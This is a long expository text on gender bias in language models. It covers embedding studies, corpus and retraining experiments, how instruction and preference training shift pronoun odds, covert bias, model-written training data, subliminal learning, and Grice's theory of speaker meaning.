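Models can also carry a gender association from a thing mentioned in a prompt to a person who is merely near it. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", and asked for the person's likely gender. Walking past the store is almost no evidence of gender, even if shopping there might be some. Yet when the person only came near something associated with women, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the sentence mentioned nothing gendered. Across all 124 things tested, being near something had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

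Chen and colleagues found much the same effect in next-word probabilities. In four base models, a sentence about walking past something gendered roughly doubled the odds of the stereotypical pronoun. The effect was 81% as large as when the person engaged with the thing. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because even neutral things shifted the odds a little towards "she". The models were also fairly small, and the prompts were only a sentence or two long. Because the researchers varied only the prompt, the experiment shows that the wording caused the change in the odds, but not which training texts led the models to respond this way.

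### Gender as a direction inside the model

Researchers first studied such associations in the word embeddings of earlier systems. A word's embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one position from the other, and looked for a direction that the differences had in common. An occupation's place along this gender direction measures how strongly the text associates it with women or men. A year later Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan reported in *Science* that such embeddings reproduce many human associations, some of them harmless, such as those about flowers and insects, and others about race and gender. In a sentence that Resnik quotes, they wrote that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

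The 2016 paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* became famous for the analogy in its title. To complete such an analogy, a program usually takes the position of "programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the nearest word, excluding the three it started with. It therefore can't return "man is to programmer as woman is to programmer", even if "programmer" is the nearest word by a wide margin. The test has to return a different word even when an occupation is neutral, and readers may take that word as evidence of sexism when it only reflects the exclusion rule.

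This objection doesn't apply to measuring where an occupation falls along the gender direction, because it can fall at the midpoint. Nor does it apply to comparing how close an occupation is to words for women and to words for men. The associations therefore don't depend on the striking analogies, which are weaker evidence than they look.

Embeddings of that period gave each word one fixed list of numbers. A current model computes a new list each time a word appears, using the words around it. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found a gender direction in these newer lists too. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and averaged each word's numbers over 6,000 sentences based on Wikipedia. In each of four models, one direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in the differences between paired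 words.

To check that this direction carries information about gender, the researchers tested it on 470 first names they had not used to find it. They reduced each name to one number, its place along the direction, and had a simple program guess from that number whether the name was mostly a woman's or a man's. The program was right for 68% to 81% of the names, depending on the model. With the full list of thousands of numbers for each name, it was right for 66% to 77%, so the single number held about as much usable information about a name's gender as the full list. With a random direction, the program did little better than chance.

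A name's place along the gender direction also depended on the sentence, moving towards the female end if the person was described as a nurse and towards the male end if described as a comedian. An and colleagues then gave the models short biographies and asked for the person's occupation, changing only the first name. The models identified mostly female occupations correctly more often when the name was female, and mostly male occupations more often when it was male. Because only the name changed, it must have caused the difference. But a name's place along the gender direction was only weakly related to the models' answers, so finding gender inside a model is not enough to predict how skewed its outputs will be.

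### Comparing the corpus with the outputs

The simplest way to connect a corpus with a model's outputs is to count the same skew in both. Thaler and colleagues did this for the base version of Olmo 7B. They gave it openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and compared its continuations with their counts from Dolma. Occupations that appeared with more female words in the corpus also had more women in the outputs. On average, though, the share of women was 8.5 percentage points lower in the outputs than in the corpus. The gap was widest in farming, fishing and forestry, at 15.7 points. Cleaning was the only one of 22 sectors where the share was higher in the outputs, by 2.7 points.

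This is amplification relative to the corpus, and more than the loss derivation predicts for ordinary sampling. Some of it may come from how the researchers counted. Their corpus count included gendered words about other people in the same sentence. For the outputs, they discarded any text that contained both male and female words, which removes many mentions of other people. Suppose 20% of the gendered words that refer to plumbers are female, but a quarter of all gendered words near "plumber" refer to someone else, and half of those are female. The corpus count would then be 27.5% female. A model that reproduced the true figure of 20% would appear to have lowered the female share by 7.5 points, nearly as much as the gap the researchers found.

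The prompts may account for another part. An opening about "the plumber" on a typical day describes plumbers in general, while many sentences in a corpus are about a particular, named plumber. Writers have long used "he" for people in general, so a model could match its corpus in each kind of context and still write "he" more often than the overall count suggests. Not all base models lean towards "he". Gadhia and colleagues compared the base version of the later Olmo 3 with US labour statistics, rather than with corpus counts, and found that it overrepresented women in nearly all of 84 occupations.

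A match between the skew in a corpus and the skew in a model's outputs does not show that the pronouns near an occupation are responsible. A base model learns only from its corpus, so its habits must come from there in some way. But an occupation that appears with "he" also appears with male names, words for male relatives and hobbies that writers associate with men, and any of these could produce the skew in the outputs.

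How often a word's masculine and feminine forms appear in training text can also be a poor guide to which form a system will choose. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* compared these frequencies with the choices the speech translation systems made. When one of the systems, a Transformer, chose a feminine form in Spanish, that form was less common in the training text than the masculine one in 173 of 197 cases. A system that simply used the more common form of each word would rarely do this. The French and Italian results were similar. The study concludes that the systems learn that masculine forms are more common in general, rather than following the frequencies term by term.

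The first half of that conclusion is consistent with the loss derivation, because the derivation concerns frequencies in a given context, and here the context includes a voice. "Diventato" ("become", said by a man) may be more common than the feminine "diventata" in the training text as a whole, while "diventata" is much more common in translations of women's speech. A system that learned the frequencies for women's speech would choose the feminine form for a woman, despite its being less common overall, and would get a lower loss by doing so.

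The researchers also tested the Transformer without the voice, by replacing the audio information with zeros. On average, it then gave masculine forms a probability of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with their share of 0.68 to 0.71 in the training text. For "diventato" in one sentence, the masculine share in the text was 0.57 and the probability without audio was 0.85. With the audio, the system gave the feminine form a probability of 0.99. So the system's learned language patterns favour masculine forms more strongly than its training text does, but the voice can override this preference. The figures without audio are approximate, because the system was never trained on strings of zeros. Results from Conformers, which have a different design, suggest that the amplification is not a general rule. Without audio, they gave masculine forms a probability of only 0.63 to 0.64, below the share in the text.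 They also made more mistakes about women, choosing the right form for female speakers at most half the time.

The researchers masked small portions of the audio to see which parts mattered. Masking between 1% and 20% of the most influential portions reversed the Transformer's choice of gender in 37% to 47% of cases. The most influential word was often "I", which has no gender in English but carries the sound of the speaker's voice. Masking, like changing a name or a prompt, can show that part of the input caused a particular output, but finding the effects of a training corpus requires changing the corpus.

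### Changing the corpus and training again

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, were the first to do this with a family of modern language models. They had saved each model many times during training and knew exactly which text it had seen between saves. They went back to a point 7% before the end of training, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and trained again on the otherwise unchanged text in the same order. They did this with models of four sizes, and for one of them they also repeated it with the last 21% of training.

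The researchers then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." In this version, the score was how often a model preferred the more stereotypical pronoun. The edited text lowered the score at every model size. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on a second gender test, but its results varied so much during training that the researchers questioned its reliability. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

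Because everything else stayed the same, the pronouns must have caused the change. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of counts can provide. But the edit removed "he" almost everywhere at once, so we can't tell from the result whether the models learned something new about developers in particular or became more likely to use "she" in general.

The experiment also bears on intent-based accounts. After the edit, a sentence that an author wrote about a particular man refers to him as "she". No author meant the edited sentence, and it is false if the man was real, but the models still learned from it. Training responds to which words occur together, whether or not anyone put them together to say something.

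Newer work confirms the result with finer edits. Besides their experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues looked for occupations on which Olmo 2 showed a gender bias early in pretraining. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it. They then edited only the documents that mentioned those occupations. They changed pronouns to "she" for the stereotypically male occupations and, in a separate run, to "he" for the stereotypically female ones. The gap shrank in both cases, for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained each version three times because identical training on identical text gives slightly different models.

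These edits affected only short stretches of training, and the models had already learned from unedited text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained models on an edited corpus from the start. That usually takes too much computing, so they used a very small model and a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. This cut a training run from more than 500 hours on a graphics processor to about 30. In the original corpus, words for men were twice as common as words for women (2.07% of the text against 1.03%). For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed.

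For the surgeon sentences, this procedure would produce 1,000 with "he" and 1,000 with "she", and the loss would be lowest at q = 0.5. As this calculation suggests, the model trained on the balanced corpus was clearly less biased than one trained on the original, on a score that combined two standard tests of stereotypes. Because the copies had made the corpus 59% larger, Trhlik and colleagues also trained a model on the original corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated. Its language ability declined as much as the balanced model's, but its bias fell only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from the balance rather than the extra text.

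This is the best evidence that the balance of a whole corpus affects how biased a model becomes, but the model is unlike today's assistants. It is tiny, and it learned to fill in hidden words in a sentence instead of predicting the next word. The tests also compare ready-made sentences rather than stories the model writes itself. Nadkarni and colleagues caution that reducing a bias by changing the text shows that the text is one cause of the bias, but not that it is the only cause or even the main one. This caution applies to all three experiments.

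### Is harmful bias inevitable?

Resnik argues that no such repair can solve the problem, because harmful bias follows from what a language model is. The argument starts from three statements about nurses in the United States today: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and most would wear a dress to a formal event. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if people rely on it. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

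"Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of how society has divided up work. A program that learns only by predicting text does not distinguish between these two kinds of pattern. Both help with prediction, so training rewards both. Resnik therefore sees a model's reproduction of human prejudices as a result of its design, not of a bug that could be fixed.

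The loss formula supports part of this. It has no term for why a pattern exists, so the training signal cannot treat a definition and a stereotype differently. Resnik goes further and says that trained models have no basis for telling the two apart. That does not follow, because text contains evidence of the difference. People write "male nurse" far more often than they write about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare, and they write articles arguing that nursing is not women's work. A model that predicts such articles well needs to capture some of the distinction. Resnik acknowledges having no proof that models lack it and accepts that they can describe it when asked, but replies that a model's answers to direct questions are poor evidence of what it has learned.

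The argument that pretraining passes on skews is sound even if Resnik is wrong about what models can distinguish. If 90% of the nurses in a corpus are "she", even a model that perfectly represents the difference between definitions and stereotypes will get the lowest loss by giving "she" a probability of 0.9 in a sentence that leaves the gender open. The pattern is just as useful for prediction when the model represents it as a stereotype.

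The claim that bias is inevitable is harder to defend, because the experiments with edited corpora show that the same method produces less bias from different text. Resnik concedes that the conclusion rests on assumptions that could change, including that developers train a single model for all purposes, that they use a huge and largely unselected mass of human writing, and that the model learns from text alone.

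Those experiments, however, dealt with one kind of skew that researchers already knew about and could correct with a list of words. Nobody has a list of every objectionable pattern in trillions of words, and what people object to changes over time. Resnik mentions, for example, that wearing glasses once carried a stigma. Indirect associations make the task harder, since a pattern can survive after someone has edited every sentence that states it directly. Any general-purpose model trained on unselected text will probably have some skews that people have good reason to object to, though any particular one may still be correctable.

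Facts about training can't show whether a skew is harmful. A tendency to predict "she" for nurses may be harmless in one use and unfair in another, even though the training loss is the same in both. Resnik deliberately leaves open what counts as harmful, and reports finding surprisingly few systematic studies of actual harm caused by language models, as opposed to laboratory tests that point to a risk of it.

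Resnik would prefer developers to build models that distinguish what a word means from what usually accompanies it. Most developers instead try to correct a model after pretraining. Resnik expects this to have limited success, because a correction strong enough to remove every objectionable association could also destroy much of what makes the model useful.

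## How later training weakens, reverses or spreads the skew

A base model that writes "he" for 70% of surgeons usually goes through post-training before the public can use it. The first step, instruction tuning, is a kind of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model moves towards the proportions in the example answers. If half the surgeons in those answers are women, the loss is lowest at an even split, and the share of "he" will start to fall from 70% towards 50%. It may not fall far, because few of the examples are likely to mention a surgeon. In contexts that the examples don't cover, the model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, except where training on one context also changes its output in others because they share the same weights.

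Preference alignment, the second step, doesn't give the model a text to match, so a different formula describes its effect.

### How preference training changes the odds

Developers start from a copy of the model from before this step, called the reference model. Raters choose between pairs of answers, and their choices determine a reward, a number that is higher for the answers they tend to prefer. Training then adjusts the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, explains that without the penalty, the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit errors in the reward. A setting called β (beta) controls how heavy the penalty is.

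Let p be the reference model's probability of "he" for the surgeon, and q the new model's. Training looks for the q that maximises

q · r(he) + (1 − q) · r(she) − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

where r is the reward. The part in square brackets is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Setting the slope to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp((r(he) − r(she))/β)

So training multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward and on β. For any number of possible answers, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same relation for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without first building a separate reward model.

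If the raters care only about whether a story is well written, "he" and "she" earn the same reward, the factor is 1, and the odds stay at 7 to 3. The skew survives because the comparisons favor neither pronoun. If "she" instead earns 0.1 more and β is also 0.1, the odds of "he" are divided by e, about 2.72, falling from 2.33 to 0.86. The share of "he" drops from 70% to about 46%, which reverses the skew.

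A reward difference of 0.1 is very small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for such comparisons, raters with this difference in reward who see two stories identical except for the pronoun pick the one with "she" 52.5% of the time. An investigator would need about 1,500 of these pairs for a 50% chance of distinguishing the raters' choices from coin tosses. The table shows how a 70% share of "he" changes under different settings.

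| Extra reward for "she" | Raters pick "she" | Share of "he" at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 68.9% | 58.6% | 16.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 65.6% | 24.0% | under 0.1% |

In the first row, evenly divided raters never produce an even split in the outputs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a flaw in the method. Even if the reward captures the raters' preferences perfectly, the trained model keeps part of the reference model's skew, and replacing the penalty with another measure of distance does not remove it. At β = 1, for instance, the model writes "she" for only 32% of surgeons even when 52.5% of raters prefer it. The last column shows the opposite problem, which the paper calls preference collapse. When the penalty is very light,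 a slight majority among the raters becomes near unanimity in the outputs.

(The formula gives the point at which training would settle if it ran to the end with unlimited flexibility. Real training stops earlier, and the shared weights get in the way, so the percentages are a guide to direction more than to size.)

"She" can receive a higher reward in training even if raters hold no view about women. *BA-DPO* (2026), a proposal for correcting raters' shared biases, points out that if raters consistently favour answers signed with names from one demographic group, training treats the signature as a mark of quality. The same happens with long answers and tidy formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered one feature of an answer at a time and concluded that standard preference training magnifies subtle quirks of this kind in the data. If the stories about women in a set of comparisons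 happened to be a little longer than the stories about men, some of the reward for length could go to "she".

Preference training can also deepen a skew. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that the base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds a·ln(p) to the reward of an answer with probability p. The rule then makes the new probability proportional to p raised to the power 1 + a/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If a equals β, this squares the odds, so 70% becomes about 84%. Because this sharpening is in the weights, users get it even at a temperature of 1.

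### Olmo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues traced how post-training changed the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. They requested stories of up to 300 words about a fictional worker from the base model and from the versions saved after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The worker had one of 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, and either had or had not been to university. The researchers sampled at four temperatures between 0.2 and 1 and collected 19,200 stories.

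Half of the requests stated the worker's gender. The other half invited the model to fill in missing details "(for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". A second language model then read each story and labeled the worker as male, female or neither. When the request had stated a gender, the second model's labels matched it 90.5% of the time.

When the model chose a worker's gender, post-training raised the odds that it would choose a woman. The table gives the odds ratio at each stage compared with the base model, and the share of women that ratio would produce in an occupation where the base model had made 50% or 10% of the workers women.

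| Stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 26% |

The rise after the first step is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. The base model received the request as a description with the opening words of a story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction, so some of the jump to 2.31 may come from the change of wording. The three later versions all received the same text, but the differences between them are small and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. There is good evidence that post-training as a whole moved Olmo 3 towards women, but weaker evidence that every step contributed.

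The instruction-tuning data, about 2.1 million requests with answers, does not seem to explain the shift toward women. It contains only 7.7% more female words than male words. A model that started from an even split and moved to this ratio would make 51.9% of its workers women, far short of the 70% that an odds ratio of 2.31 implies. Where the data mentions one of the 15 occupations, the person is usually a man, which should have pushed the model toward men.

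Neither count is conclusive, because a model learns frequencies within each context. The data could contain mostly male engineers in factual answers and mostly female ones in short stories, and a model asked for a short story would follow the stories. The researchers did not count stories separately. Preference training raised the odds from 2.31 to 2.77, a factor of 1.2. At β = 0.1, that increase would require a reward difference of 0.018, which corresponds to raters picking the woman's story 50.5% of the time. Nobody could detect such a small preference by reading the comparisons, and there is no sign that anyone planned its effect.

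Post-training changed the overall share of women much more than it changed which occupations they appeared in. The odds that a worker was female were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. If the model made 80% of artists women, those ratios would imply 97% of secretaries and about 2% of carpenters. The ranking of occupations that the base model had learned remained after post-training. Higher sampling temperatures lowered the odds of a female worker, as expected for occupations that already lean female.

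Post-training also changed the stories whose prompts stated a gender, though less visibly. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Instruction tuning increased variety by 0.99 standard deviations in the stories about men but only 0.27 in those about women. After the two later steps, the increase for women was no longer statistically significant. At each stage of post-training, the stories about women were an estimated half a standard deviation or so less varied than those about men. So the finished model writes about women more often, but its stories are more predictable when a user asks for a woman than when a user asks for a man. The difference in variety largely disappeared when the model chose the gender.

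### Why two Olmo base models lean opposite ways

Compared with US labour statistics, the base version of Olmo 3 leans towards women, while the earlier Olmo 7B, which Thaler and colleagues studied, leans towards men. The two models learned from different corpora, and the newer one may include text by earlier chatbots, which has its own patterns. The prompts also differed, since Thaler and colleagues used openings about plumbers in general, while Gadhia and colleagues asked for an individual with a name and a gender. A model can continue a general statement with "he" and still invent a plumber called Maria when asked for a character. We can't tell how much each difference matters without running both tests on both models, and neither result supports a general claim about base models.

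The two studies do agree on the direction of post-training. Thaler and colleagues tested two tuned versions of Olmo 7B and found that instruction tuning brought the portrayal of workers closer to balance, and that the version with preference training as well overrepresented women in most occupations. They measured how far each group of occupations was from an even split, on a scale where 0 is even and 0.5 is all one gender. Computing and mathematics went from 0.37 in the base model to 0.01 after instruction tuning, then back up to 0.18 after preference training. Cleaning, which had started almost even at 0.04, ended at 0.33. (Here too the base model received openings to continue and the tuned versions received questions.)

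The data for these steps leaned male. In the instruction data, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the male imbalance was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training responds to the difference between the two sets, so it could plausibly have pushed the model towards female-leaning outputs even though the preferred answers also leaned male. Nobody retrained the model on altered comparisons to confirm this.

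Researchers often call such a result overcorrection, meaning that a change moved the outputs past the target. The term is clear only if the target is stated. For example, if women make up 20% of an occupation and half the workers a model describes in it are women, the model has overshot a target based on labour statistics but exactly met a target of an even split.

### Fair answers to direct questions

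Post-training can also change a model's behaviour in one kind of task but not in another. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They showed language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. The models linked the dialect with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the same models gave mostly favourable answers. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers without removing the associations with dialect. Bias is called overt here when a question names the group, and covert when the model has to react to a cue such as dialect or a name, or fill in a detail.

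The preference formula suggests how this can happen. Raters who compare answers to "What are Black people like?" will reward the respectful one, which changes the odds in that context. They are much less likely to see two assessments of a stranger that differ because of the stranger's dialect. If the comparisons never involve an association, the reward does not depend on it, and the odds from earlier training remain.

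The models in that study are old, but later work found similar gaps in newer ones. In 2025 Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological association test for models that pass ordinary bias questionnaires. In a typical task, the models had to assign words about home and work to either "Julia" or "Ben", and they did so along stereotypical lines.

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked*, compared direct questions with a task closer to everyday use, writing for the media. They first asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs 22 roles in their country, including 12 occupations and 10 household activities. Only 30 respondents were American because good US statistics already exist, and their answers matched those statistics closely, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then put the survey's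 questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1. In separate requests that didn't mention gender, they asked the models to write material for videos, podcasts, films and images in which, for example, an Indian person performs the role.

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that correlated well with the survey, at 0.81 on average. Averaged across the roles, those answers corresponded to a male share of about 44%, while the characters in the models' media writing were 66% male. Analyses of film and television put the male share at about 75%. The 44% is approximate because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often men" into percentages. The gap was widest for cooks, who were 16% male in the direct answers and 79% male in the scripts.

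Part of the average gap could come from sampling. At the temperature used, 0.3, a learned share of 55% becomes 66%. But a low temperature only enlarges a majority, so it can't turn cooks from mostly women into mostly men. The models seem to have learned one pattern for statements about who cooks and another for scripts with a cook in them, and scripts written by people have long favoured men.

The size of the shift towards men depended heavily on the language of the request. In English, the shift was small and not statistically significant for Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, while Hausa showed no effect. A developer who tested only in English would have missed most of the shift. English-language testing may also help explain why other audits, including the one of Olmo 3, find stories that lean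 towards women.

UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, was the only one of the eight whose media writing moved towards women, though the result was borderline. Its developers wanted a model that could help with maternal health, so they fine-tuned it on conversations in which most of the users were pregnant women and new mothers. This training may have led the model to write more heroines.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried to correct the shift by adding an instruction. Telling the models to represent genders in a balanced way, or not to default to a male protagonist, made every model except UlizaLlama3 overshoot the target towards women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. A negative correlation means the model had begun to put women in roles that people in the country associate with men, and men in roles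 they associate with women. An instruction to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results. The researchers add that the survey is a debatable target, since a model that matched it would reproduce patterns the country may be trying to change.

The bias a model shows on an open task can change with irrelevant context, so the task doesn't simply reveal a true bias that a direct question hides. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five models fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." Given these sentences alone, four of the five models followed the expected stereotypes. The researchers then added a sentence in front saying that the customer's car would be ready in the morning, using "her"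 or "his" for the customer. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, yet the correlation with stereotypes weakened or vanished in nearly every case, and in most models the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's.

A score from a test with isolated sentences may therefore be weak evidence about longer texts, and the same problem applies to open tasks. Models have many tendencies that depend on context, and post-training changes some of them. A claim that post-training "reduced the bias" of a model needs to specify the task and, given the evidence from India and Nigeria, the language.

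### Training on text that models wrote

A skew that survives post-training can spread to other models through their training data, which may include model-written text from the web and text that developers generate on purpose. The temperature formula illustrates how repetition could amplify the skew. Suppose a model with a 70% share of "he" writes a corpus at a temperature of 0.9, a second model learns that corpus perfectly and writes the next one at the same temperature, and so on. Each round raises the odds to the power 1/0.9, so the share reaches 81% after five rounds. At a temperature of 0.7, it would be over 99%. At a temperature of 1, the share has no tendency to rise but drifts by chance, and wording that happens to drop out of one round's text is hard for the next model to recover.

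In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model, with 0.5 billion weights, on text it had partly written. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. They then gave it the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it write the rest at a temperature of 0.9, so roughly half of the new text was its own. They trained the model on these new biographies, had it write another set, and repeated this five times.

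To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. Their score combines the gaps, across all professions, between how often the model chose correctly for men and for women. The score rose from 13.18 after training on the human text to a peak of 20.37 in the fourth round, then fell to 19.38 after the fifth. The change followed existing associations, as the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

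Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general quality visibly declines. Their results support this for the first round, when the bias score reached 15.84 while the score on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 42.14 to 41.97. By the fifth round, the knowledge score had fallen to 32.08. The model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but that text was easier to predict because the model had written more and more of it.

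Other results in the study are less regular. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the bias score rose to 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45, close to where it began. By then the model scored 24.63 on the knowledge test, about the score from guessing on its four-option questions. A model that recognises professions badly for everyone has less room to treat women and men differently. On a separate test, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence rose at first but ended slightly below its starting point.

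Another version of the experiment trained a fresh copy of the model on each round's text instead of retraining the same one. The bias score still rose, though less steadily, to between 14.15 and 18.34 with the partly human biographies. This indicates that the text itself accounts for some of the effect and that repeatedly training one model adds to it.

The conditions were severe because, apart from the opening tokens or the three examples, each round used only model-written text and discarded the previous round's. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found that keeping enough human text in the mix prevents or limits the general decline in quality. It may also limit the growth of bias. The process can enlarge a majority of either sex. For example, a model that makes most of its fictional scientists women, and writes the next model's training stories at a low temperature, would pass on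 a larger female majority than it learned.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

An experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests that removing everything that mentions gender from model-written text might not be enough to stop a skew from spreading. They set up one model, the teacher, to name an animal such as the owl as its favourite, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often than before. They called this subliminal learning.

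Shared weights probably explain the transfer. A teacher model prompted to favour owls also generates slightly different numbers, because the same weights produce both the preference and the numbers. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to match those numbers, the adjustments may also move it towards favouring owls. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument of this kind for teachers and students with the same starting weights, and found no transfer between unrelated models in their tests.

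Later studies disagree about what else the effect needs. Much of the disagreement concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same standard introduction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test left the introduction out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models, including a version of Olmo 3.

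Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect with full fine-tuning, in a very small model. They also found that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, their corpus or even their design, though the effect is much stronger when they do. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did, and the typical gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, this happened for 19% of students, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Preferences transferred more evenly between models when the student instead learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. But those lists include probabilities for the names of animals, so the signal is less hidden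 than in a list of numbers.

The most recent paper, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), partly reconciles these findings. It reports that the effect is typically absent under full fine-tuning but appears when training restricts how far the weights can move, although one might expect such restrictions to protect the student. More training data also made the effect stronger. Together, the findings suggest that the effect occurs when a student closely related to the teacher trains on a lot of the teacher's text under some constraint on its weights. Developers who fine-tune a model on its own outputs with little compute can easily meet all of these conditions.

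A student model sometimes picks up its teacher's association with a subject but not the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, instructed some teachers to love cats and others to hate them. Before training, the student model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers. Students of the cat-loving teachers did so in 42%, and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%. For other traits, more of the attitude passed to the student. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved the colour crimson called it their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% when the teacher hated it.

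These follow-up experiments mostly tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and in most of them the researchers had made the teacher's preference unusually strong. A tendency to write surgeons as men is weaker than those preferences, and none of the experiments tested whether it would pass from teacher to student through numbers. There is better evidence that gender skews spread through ordinary model-written stories with the pronouns left in.

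## Speaker meaning: bias as something somebody meant

On the first of the three accounts, a language model's output is biased when somebody means something prejudiced by it. People usually think of sexist remarks this way, which is why "I didn't mean it like that" can work as a defence. But the skews described so far came from proportions in text, sampling settings and small differences in reward, and few of the people involved wanted to say anything about women or surgeons. Whether anybody meant something prejudiced by the outputs depends on what meaning something involves.

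### Grice's three conditions

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two senses of the word "mean". Spots can mean measles, and three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But the bus may have empty seats, because the conductor who rang the bell can be mistaken. The spots are only evidence of an illness, whereas the conductor is telling people something. A researcher might say that nine male surgeons in ten stories "means" the corpus leaned male, using the word in the first sense. The second sense is speaker meaning, which Grice analyzes in three steps.

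1. The speaker intends an utterance to make an audience believe something. This can't be enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to suspect that man, but doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief.
2. The speaker also intends the audience to recognise this intention. That excludes the handkerchief, which works only if the detective doesn't see through it. But when Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and makes no secret of it. He has still shown her this and not told her.
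3. The speaker intends the recognition to help produce the belief. Salome only has to look at the head. Grice contrasts showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had come across it by accident. The drawing tells him nothing unless he takes it that somebody is trying to inform him.

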